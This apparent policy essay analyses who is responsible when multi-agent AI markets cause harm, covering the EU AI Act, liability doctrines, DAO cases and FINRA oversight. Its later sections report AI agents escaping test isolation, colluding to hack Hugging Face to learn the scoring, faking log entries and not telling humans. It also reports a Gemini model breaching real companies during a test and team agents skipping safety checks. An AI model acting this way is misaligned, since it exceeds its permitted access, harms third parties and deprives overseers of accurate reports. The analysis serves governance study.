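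None of these duties applies yet. The July regulation postponed the rules for the listed uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The Council of the EU explained during the negotiations that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Companies also have few standards or guidelines to help them prepare. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards the Act relies on, which covers quality management. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on which systems are high-risk and who is responsible along the supply chain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its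 behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. This is a problem for peer enforcement because agents can pick up behaviour from one another that no provider tested.

### One company, a consortium or nobody

Different people can hold the legal duties for the same software, depending on where it runs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a design with separate branches for making rules, carrying out tasks and judging results. The design could run inside a single company, across a joint venture, or on an open network governed by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members typically vote with tokens. Ruan's foundation is building the network and has its own token, so the paper is partly promotional. The example is still useful because the branches stay the same in each setting while the people a regulator could contact change.

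| Form of control | Likely provider | Likely deployer | Who can stop the enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | The company, if it launches the system under its own name | The same company | Its staff |
| Consortium | The consortium's own company, or the members behind the launch | The members that control its use | Whoever the members have appointed |
| No operator | Perhaps the people who launched it | Unclear, since no one has authority over it | Nobody directly |

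A company that buys its AI judge can still become the provider. Under the amended wording in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

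Consortium members would be wise to agree in advance on who is the system's provider. The GDPR has rules for joint controllers, but the AI Act has no equivalent for joint providers. Members can form a company to run the system or name one member as its provider.

Identifying the provider is harder when 100 firms connect their agents and the group starts to behave like a single system. Each agent has a provider, and connecting it to a market is not necessarily a substantial modification, especially if its provider designed it for such markets. Nobody developed the group as a whole or launched it under their own name. The best candidate is whoever supplied the shared rules and judge, because that component has a definite purpose, but that provider would not be responsible for everything the 100 agents do together.

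If a system has no operator, its launch matters most. People who put a high-risk system into service remain its provider even if they give up the power to change it. If they left no way to halt it, they arguably breached Article 14 on the first day. Publishing the code as open source would not exempt them, because the Act's general open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems. However, Article 25 does not require people who publish only a free, open-source component, such as a registry, to sign agreements with the providers who use it. A group that launches a system anonymously might escape these duties in practice.

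In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment when something enters the market. That design suits a packaged product better than a population of agents that changes every day.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, keeps organisations answerable for what their agents do, however autonomous the agents are. It recommends limiting each agent's powers and access beforehand, deciding which steps need human approval, and testing and monitoring the agents in use. This avoids the EU's long argument about categories. In a market without an operator, however, each owner would be answerable for its own agent, but nobody would be answerable for the shared judge.

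The United States has no general federal AI statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs an initiative on standards for agents, and federal bank supervisors have revised their guidance on model risk. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* describes Singapore's framework and these US efforts as moving towards similar controls, including traceable decisions, limited autonomy and a right to intervene. A willing company can follow these measures, but they do not create a party to bear legal duties where there is none.

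State laws have assigned duties to much the same roles as EU law. Colorado's 2024 AI act, which legislators later postponed, gave duties to developers and deployers of high-risk systems. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to their developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies cannot be sure which state laws will last.

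### A regulator with no one to address

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that every major framework for governing AI presupposes someone who can receive an order and carry it out. Licences, audits and fines all depend on such a person, and so does a duty to build in safeguards, because a regulator still has to tell someone to build them. This approach requires an identifiable responsible party, detectable conduct, an authority with jurisdiction, and a party whose compliance would change the system.

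Decentralised AI can fail on any of these, but Hu and Rong focus on two failures. In an accountability gap, nobody can find a responsible person. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities can find one, but that person cannot change the running system.

Hu and Rong give the example of Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where the money came from. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept processing transactions. Hu and Rong see the same problem with the A-corp, the company run by AI agents that Arbel and colleagues propose. An A-corp gives a court somebody to sue, but a judgment against its owners would not halt agents that run on freely available models and computers nobody controls.

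Yan and colleagues conclude that rules should move into the protocol, the shared software that agents must use to deal with each other. They call this regimented enforcement, and it would make violations impossible. One of their examples is ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for commerce between agents, which holds payment for a job in escrow until an evaluator confirms the work. If an agent skips the evaluation, the payment fails.

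Hu and Rong recognise that this gives a lot of power to whoever writes the protocol, so they set four conditions.

- Legitimacy requires some accepted authority for deciding what agents can do. Votes by token holders are a weak source of it, because rich holders dominate, few people vote and outsiders have no say.
- Contestability requires a way to challenge and revise the rules, such as an upgrade procedure or an expiry date.
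- Transparency requires a readable account of the values and trade-offs in the protocol, since publishing the code is not enough.
- Non-domination means that no designer, wealthy token holder or powerful node operator can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

These are good conditions, but meeting them partly removes the problem that led to them. If people can revise a protocol, a court can order them to do so. A system that meets the second condition therefore has something close to an operator, at least while those people can be identified, and a system with no operator would struggle to meet it.

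### Who is still within reach

The usual reply is that every system still depends on people. Developers write the code, other companies host the websites and models, owners collect the profits, and payment firms turn tokens into ordinary money. A regulator can direct rules at any of them.

Tornado Cash supports this reply too. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 and lifted the sanctions in 2025, after an appeals court ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property the Treasury could block. The contracts kept running under the sanctions, but Hu and Rong cite research showing that transaction volume fell sharply because intermediaries complied. Hu and Rong also accept that the law can still reach the people who build the underlying infrastructure, and that there are fewer of them than there are agents.

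This reply is strong for most markets. A firm that sells batteries has a warehouse, a bank account and probably a contract with an AI company. ERC-8183 also requires an evaluator before any money moves, and if that evaluator is a company, a court can give it orders.

The reply is weaker if agents sell purely digital services for cryptocurrency. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, where agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and have produced five generations of offspring. The agents run on hardware that hides their computation even from the machine's administrator, and according to Hu and Rong, the people who started the system cannot inspect, defund or terminate them. Regulators could still press exchanges and hardware makers, but this method is imprecise. A payment company that cuts off a whole market because of one unlawful norm also cuts off the traders who were complying.

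Even an easily identified company may fail to do what the law requires. According to Soares, the EU authorities acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the AI Act about models that escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Since August, the AI Office has been able to require model providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

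### Passing every check and still discriminating

Even if regulators could reach every owner and every agent complied with its own rules, the group could still cause a harm that the rules forbid. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by researchers at the bank Santander, works through a case in lending.

Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thin files, meaning short credit histories that make estimates less certain. Each lending agent lowers an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty:

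score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ measures how cautious the agent is. In the paper's simulation, uncertainty is 0.30 for applicants with full files and 0.65 for those with thin ones. If λ is 0.3 and two applicants each have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5, the one with the full file scores 0.41 and the one with the thin file scores 0.305. If the agent approves scores of 0.4 or more, a threshold chosen here for illustration, only the applicant with the full file gets a loan. Doubling λ doubles the difference between their scores.

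The local check tests whether a lending component treats applicants with the same score in the same way. In the simulation, 200 components adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about losses. Every component did this throughout and so passed its check, but the gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41, above the limit of 0.05 set for the whole population.

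The researchers then added a monitor that tracked the overall gap. When the gap exceeded the limit, the monitor reduced the authority of the top tenth of components and applied a correction, which held the gap at 0.052. This result is idealised because the monitor measured the true gap instantly and the simulation left out the cost to the business.

The example is less collective than the paper's title suggests. A single lender using this formula would also discriminate, and a check on its approval rates would reveal it. Much of the failure comes from a weak local check. In a population of agents, a shared signal also pushes them all in the same direction.

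However, even a good check on each lender can miss some harms. Suppose three lenders each refuse 10% of applicants with little credit history. If their refusals are independent, only one applicant in 1,000 is refused by all three. If they rely on the same signal and refuse the same people, one in ten is refused by all three. Each lender's refusal rate is 10% in both cases, so checking the lenders separately would not reveal the difference.

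When one bank runs all the agents, it is responsible for the pattern. US fair-lending law has traditionally applied to a lender's overall results, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 that its rules should no longer impose liability for unintended effects. When the agents belong to different lenders, each lender can show that it met its own duties. Someone has to be responsible for measuring the joint result, which requires data from every lender, possibly including sensitive data such as ethnicity. The EU's July regulation makes this somewhat easier by allowing more providers and deployers to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Competition and privacy law still restrict what the lenders can share with each other.

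### What happened when one agent was put in charge of safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) follows up the finding by Shen and colleagues that teams of agents can behave worse than a single agent. It examines why this happens and what would fix it.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, an average of at least $1,080 across all 100 patients. The researchers compared how one agent and a team handled the trade-off. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

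With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will do on a different task.

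Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it would miss sick patients. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to about 4. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

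Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap, and neither did sending all concerns to the project manager. Making one programmer the safety lead worked much better, though not for every model. The lead had to make sure the finished program was safe and could change any file to do so. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, but it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

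This is some evidence for naming one responsible party in a consortium instead of declaring all the members responsible. It also suggests that naming someone is not enough. The project manager was responsible too, but the safety lead had a duty to examine the whole system and the power to change it. Article 26 similarly requires overseers to have authority as well as competence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach by requiring providers to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

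But the experiment does not show that legal accountability works. The safety lead was an AI agent that faced no penalty for failing. The agents all ran on Claude models and shared a goal. In a market, a safety lead that belonged to one seller could use its powers against a rival, so it would need a kind of independence that the experiment did not test.

### Stopping a distributed system

Article 14's safe halt is harder to picture for a market than for one machine, because a market has at least three things to stop: the agents, the AI judge and the penalties already in force. Switching off the judge alone would leave the other agents trading without supervision and the small firm suspended with nobody to hear its appeal. Switching off everything could leave payments unfinished. The designers have to decide beforehand what a safe state is. For example, a halt could block new trades and sanctions,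 let existing payments finish, keep stakes in escrow and pass every open suspension to a human.

A single operator can do this fairly easily if all messages and payments pass through its own servers. A consortium has to agree in advance on who may act alone in an emergency, or it will lose time gathering votes. If only the owners can stop their agents, a complete halt is unlikely. Suppose each of 100 owners has a 95% chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others. On average, five agents will still be running after an hour, and the chance that all 100 have stopped is about 0.6%.

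Without an operator, the authorities would have to rely on other companies. They could ask AI companies to stop serving the agents, hosts to shut down servers and payment firms to block transfers. This might stop most of a market quickly, but agents using downloaded models could move to other computers, so nobody could promise the safe halt that Article 14 describes.

People also need enough warning. A second simulation by the Santander researchers compared two monitors in a population of agents whose behaviour gradually drifted towards a prohibited action. One monitor watched for the prohibited action itself and gave a median of 12 steps' warning before the violation. The other compared all the agents' behaviour with what was expected and gave 65 steps' warning. The researchers had designed the drift to appear first in permitted actions, which favoured the second monitor. But even 65 steps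 is only about a minute if agents act every second. In a fast market, software should slow the agents down automatically, and a person should decide whether to resume normal speed.

That person may be out of practice. The Santander researchers point out that an analyst who has not judged loan applications for years cannot meaningfully review an agent that judges them all day. They recommend measuring people's skill before automation, giving them realistic cases to practise on, and recertifying them regularly.

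Even a system with an operator can act outside that operator's control. Soares reports that in September 2026 Google said a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, after finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. A stop button is of little use until somebody notices a problem. A market should therefore rehearse a halt with live agents and the people who would be on call, and measure how long it takes them to notice the problem and to stop the agents.

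## Who is liable when the system causes harm

If nobody stops the agents in time, someone suffers a loss and wants compensation. In the market of 100 selling agents, that could happen in three ways. The AI judge might suspend the small firm's agent although its listings were accurate. It might fail to suspend an agent that sells dangerous batteries, one of which burns down a buyer's house. Or the agents might all follow the rules but together cause damage, for example by overwhelming a courier company's booking system.

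The injured party could sue an agent's owner, the developer of the underlying model, the market's operator or whoever wrote the rules. One company may fill several of these roles. The following is a rough guide to the claims under US and European law.

| Defendant | Innocent agent suspended | Dangerous agent not stopped | Damage by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Weak against a rival, unless it knew its agent's report was false | Strong against the owner of the dangerous agent | Hard, because each owner contributed little |
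| Model developer | Very weak | Possible if the model was defective | Possible if one model's fault spread |
| Operator | Good, but the contract may cap it | Possible if it took on the job of protecting buyers | Good if it could see the danger and stop it |
| Rule-writer | Weak unless it is also the operator | Possible for physical injury | Possible but largely untested |

### Owners and the limits of agency law

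Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency's definition, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act for it and under its control, and the agent agrees to do so. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot agree in this sense, so courts can apply agency law to it only by analogy. The Restatement's commentary treats a program as its user's tool, as the Uniform Act's drafters did.

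Kolt finds agency law good at describing what can go wrong. An agent may know things its principal does not, use its discretion badly or serve someone else's interests. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale. Peer enforcement uses those same remedies. It partly addresses the problem of speed, since software can monitor software, but an AI judge can still examine only what an agent did and wrote, not how it reached its decision.

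Riedl and Desai (2025) add in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have thought hard about making an agent do what its user wants, but much less about loyalty or the third parties the agent deals with. The small firm is a third party to every agent that reported it.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, a seller would be liable for its agent's false safety claim without proof of carelessness. But as O'Keefe pointed out, an agent without legal duties cannot commit a legal wrong. Employers are also not usually liable for wrongs by independent contractors, and an agent that a firm rents for an hour looks more like a contractor than an employee.

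Negligent supervision avoids both problems because it concerns the owner's own carelessness. Frankfurt Kurnit's law firm post *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that courts may ask, for instance, whether a company took reasonable care in choosing its AI vendor. The claimant also has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its details, so a claimant may succeed even though, as Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents*, developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what these systems will do. For example, a firm that tells an agent to maximise sales can foresee misleading claims. If the firm has already received three warnings from the market about its agent, it has very little defence left, so records of sanctions could help victims.

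Since January 2026, the California statute AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The lawyer Anita Srinivasan (2026) points out that current thinking about liability, including this statute, assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute doesn't determine which of 100 owners is to blame.

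### The seller that did nothing wrong

The small firm's best claim is against the operator for breaking the market's terms, which will probably cap compensation. If the firm loses $500 a day for 20 days and the cap is the $1,200 it paid in fees last year, it recovers 12% of its $10,000 loss. English courts can disregard an unreasonable cap in standard terms, while US courts usually enforce caps in contracts between businesses.

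The firm has no contract with the developer of the judge's model or with an outside author of the norms, so it would have to sue them for negligence. Courts in both countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. In the US this is called the economic loss rule. Without it, one bad software update could make a developer liable to everybody who lost a sale.

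Claims against the rivals are weak as long as no human there knew about the reports. The small firm can change that by writing to the rivals' managers with proof that its listings were accurate. A manager who then leaves the report in place is in a much worse legal position than one who never heard of it.

### The seller that nobody stopped

The buyer whose house burned down can sue the battery's seller, whatever the seller's agent did. The operator's liability matters if the seller is bankrupt or out of reach. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable (liable without fault) for a laptop battery that exploded, although another company had sold it through the site. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. In 2021, the Texas Supreme Court refused to treat Amazon as the seller in a similar case.

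Those cases depended on Amazon's role in the sale. Suing a market for policing its sellers badly is harder, because US law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from harm by others. As an exception, someone who undertakes to protect people can be liable for doing it carelessly if people rely on that protection. A market that advertises how its agents remove unsafe products encourages such reliance.

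This rule gives operators a reason to promise nothing. But it requires only reasonable care, so an operator would not be liable just because its system misses one violator in five. It could be liable if it ignored 30 accurate reports about the same battery. In the EU, such reports could also end a host's protection under the Digital Services Act, which shields hosts from liability for illegal content only while they do not know about it.

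Organizations that write rules have also been held liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against a private association that set standards for blood banks. The association had not recommended a screening test that could have caught infected blood, and a patient contracted HIV from a transfusion. If an entire market of AI agents follows one body's safety norms, that body could face a similar claim, though other US courts have often refused to hold standard-setters liable.

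### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. Courts consider a product's ability to learn after release when deciding whether it is defective, and a manufacturer can be liable for later defects while it still controls the software through updates. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them.

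The homeowner could therefore argue that the AI judge was itself defective because it passed an obviously unsafe listing. No court has yet decided how much safety people are entitled to expect from such a judge.

The small firm cannot claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Lost sales are not covered. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish an enforcement protocol may be exempt, but a company that builds the protocol into its product is not.

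A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped claimants who have to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Claimants not covered by the product directive now depend on each member state's law. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

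### The problem of many hands

Suppose the courier company's system can handle 3,000 requests a minute. The market's rules let each of the 100 agents send 50 a minute, and one morning they all do. The system receives 5,000 requests in a minute and crashes, which costs the courier $1 million. Each owner can truthfully say the crash would have happened without its agent, because the other 99 sent 4,950 requests.

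The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Courts can overcome the owners' argument by asking whether each contribution was a substantial part of the cause. But they would still have to find that each owner was careless, and 50 requests a minute was within the rules. There is a better case against whoever set the limit for each agent but forgot to limit the total number of requests.

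Joint liability lets the victim recover everything from any one wrongdoer, who can then recover the others' shares from them. The courier could collect $1 million from the richest seller, which would then have to seek $10,000 from each of the 99 others. This suits a consortium, because its members decide together and can agree on their shares in advance. It works much less well for traders who have met only through software, and it would discourage the solvent, careful firms that a market most needs.

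Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy, and decades later they could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. If a vanished agent destroyed a customer's files and could have run on any of three models, each model's developer might likewise pay in proportion to the share of agents in that market that run on its model.

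The analogy is poor because all DES pills followed the same formula, whereas an agent's risk depends on its instructions and tools as well as its model. Most US courts have refused to extend the doctrine beyond DES. It would also make a careful developer pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Finally, the doctrine is meant for plaintiffs who cannot identify who harmed them, but the courier knows who sent the requests.

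Compulsory insurance can pay the victim before anyone settles who was to blame. Drivers already have to insure, and in Britain a fund financed by motor insurers compensates the victims of untraced drivers. An agent market could refuse to register an agent without insurance. But agents built on the same model may fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year, and $2 million will be enough in more than 99% of years. If the agents only ever fail all at once, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has to pay $100 million in about one year in a hundred.

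Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* proposes making service providers liable, since they are often best placed to pay. It also proposes trace codes to track correlated failures. Insurers would need such data to set premiums. For a market with a registrar, insurance still looks like the best of these remedies, provided that a pool or a government covers losses in the rare catastrophic year.

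### Tracing responsibility through a network

Better records could make it easier to separate the contributions of the many parties involved. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes logging what each agent saw and did, and when, then using the log to graph which agents influenced which others. Each agent gets a score for its contribution to an outcome. After something goes wrong, software works backwards through the log to find the actions that contributed most, and the system can adjust the responsible agents' rewards or restrict their communication.

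Alqithami claims in the abstract that such interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of tested configurations, with up to 100 agents. But the reported results cover only 16 combinations of settings, in which 10 or 50 simulated agents shared a limited resource. They measure average reward and inequality, not whether the tracing identified the right agents, and they include no run without the framework for comparison. Average reward ranged from about 4 to 274 depending on the settings. The paper also gives no formula for the responsibility score, so it offers a design for tracing responsibility but no evidence yet that tracing works.

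Even an accurate score would not settle who is liable. The agent whose request finally crashed the courier's system might score highly even though it did only what it was entitled to do. A court would treat the score as evidence of causation but would still have to decide who had a duty and who was careless.

### When participants become partners

US courts have already dealt with software that supposedly had no operator, in cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). The founders of one trading protocol handed control to a DAO in 2021, partly hoping to escape regulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the organisation, by then called Ooki DAO. A federal court in California let the agency deliver the court papers through a chat box and an online forum, and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association.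 Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

The agency had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who voted. One of its commissioners dissented, objecting that this penalised people for taking part in governance. The definition would be awkward for a system such as AgentCity, where agents vote on the rules, because a firm might become a member through its agent's vote without any human at the firm knowing.

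In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of the same protocol sued after a thief tricked a developer and stole their cryptocurrency. The court let a negligence claim proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance tokens were partners. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, and people can form a partnership unintentionally by running a for-profit business together as co-owners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another California court accepted that three investment firms could be partners because they had allegedly helped govern the DAO. It dismissed the claims against a fourth firm, whose alleged role was smaller. Both rulings came at an early stage, when courts assume that the claimant's allegations are true.

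Sellers who only trade under shared rules each run their own business, so they do not look much like partners. They look more like partners if they vote on sanctions and divide the forfeited stakes, because they then share control and profit. Designers can reduce the risk that sellers are treated as partners by paying the forfeited stakes to victims and by having the people who govern the system act through a company with limited liability.

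*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the appeals court ruling on Tornado Cash, supports the opposite conclusion. The court reasoned that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. But it was interpreting a sanctions statute and did not decide whether the people who launched the contracts could be liable for harm.

Such a claim would have to be about the design. In *Risley v. Uniswap* (2023), a federal judge in New York dismissed securities claims against the developers of a trading protocol where others had sold scam tokens, reasoning that developers should not be liable for a third party's misuse of their code. The case is different if an enforcement protocol confiscates an innocent seller's stake while working exactly as its developers wrote it. The seller would still have to find those developers and overcome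 the courts' reluctance to compensate financial loss.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals. Under this proposal, a dangerous system with an owner is like a pit bull, and the owner pays for the harm it does. A dangerous system without an owner is like a wolf. People in medieval England killed wolves, which protected people from future harm but compensated nobody.

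### The break-in at Hugging Face

In law, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks more like an escaped pit bull than a wolf, because every agent involved belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability. Farrar's article nevertheless offers it as one version of the wolf scenario. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a Redwood Research researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

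Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody could yet say who was liable for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. No court had ruled, but the case is simpler than most because OpenAI owned, developed and operated the agents, so a claimant does not need to know which of the 700 did what. If 700 different companies had owned them, Hugging Face, like the courier, would have had to work out whose agent caused the harm.

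California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the break-in as the company's own act and calls it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

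The suit relies on two main theories. One is that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with a whole community's rights. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

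The deception theory seems easier to prove, because it depends on comparing what OpenAI said with what it did and knew. The operator of an agent market would face the same risk if it advertised that its agents police one another while its own tests showed they did so badly. The public nuisance theory is less certain, because an attack on one company does not obviously injure a whole community. The state therefore stresses the danger to critical infrastructure and the public. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one over opioids in 2021.

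Neither theory is designed to compensate Hugging Face, which would need its own claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but it requires intentional access. A court would have to decide whether the agents' purpose counts as OpenAI's when no human at the company wanted the attack. Hugging Face could avoid that question by suing for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

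### Peers who did not restrain one another

The agents at OpenAI developed their own norms without instructions to police each other, so the incident does not test a designed system of peer enforcement. They claimed ownership of tasks, asked others to hold off, vetoed plans and pressed one another to keep promises. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, another urged it to honour its commitment, and the first agent appears to have given in.

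These norms mostly protected the group's project and did little for outsiders. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part.

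At least once, an agent obeyed a peer's objection. It had asked the other agents for consent to email a researcher and request access to data, and one of them vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get access. METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack itself. On another occasion, an agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

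No agent told a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others raised the matter on the message board, as if their peers were the proper authority. METR relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, so it may have missed some cases.

About 95% of the agents ran on a single model, and they shared a goal. Among the rival agents in Ye and Steinhardt's markets, the problem was false reports rather than silence. In both cases the agents' own aims shaped what they reported, so peer reporting alone is a poor safeguard for people outside the group. After July 2026, a company that relies on copies of one model to restrain each other will struggle to argue that their failure to do so was unforeseeable.

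The incident also suggests that agents' logs may be unreliable. METR found that agents had faked some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small and obvious tests. When agents belong to different owners, a claimant may need the logs to show whose agent caused the damage, so the operator should keep them where the agents cannot access them.

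## How law already supervises private enforcement, and what agents would need

Liability applies only after someone has suffered a loss. In some fields, the law also accepts private enforcers in advance, letting a private body write rules, judge violations and remove people if it meets certain conditions. Two long-running systems do roughly what an agent market would need. One disciplines American stockbrokers, and the other decides who may keep an internet address.

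### How FINRA disciplines brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private corporation that writes conduct rules for US brokerage firms. It inspects the firms, prosecutes them before its own hearing panels, and can fine or expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, because federal law requires them to belong to a registered association and FINRA is the only one.

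The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises FINRA and can change or delete any of its rules. A firm that loses before a hearing panel can appeal to another body within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

This statutory backing lets FINRA discipline people whom a contract would not bind. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* describes a firm's owner who prepared misleading documents used to sell $130,000 in bonds to four investors. FINRA ordered him to repay the money and barred him from working with any member firm. He argued that a private body should not be able to discipline someone who had never joined it, but in June 2026 an appeals court upheld FINRA's power to discipline him. An agent market that relies on its entry terms has no such power over outsiders.

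### Alpine and instant expulsion

In 2019 FINRA filed a complaint accusing Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered that Alpine be expelled, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, and stop the conduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that, while the appeal was pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In April 2023 FINRA began an expedited proceeding that could have expelled Alpine immediately.

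In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the time for requesting a review had passed. The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may help a government agency enforce the law only if the agency stays in control. An expelled broker could be out of business before the SEC looked at the case, and a later review would not revive it. The ruling was preliminary. The court found that Alpine would probably win on this point, but it let FINRA's expedited proceeding continue.

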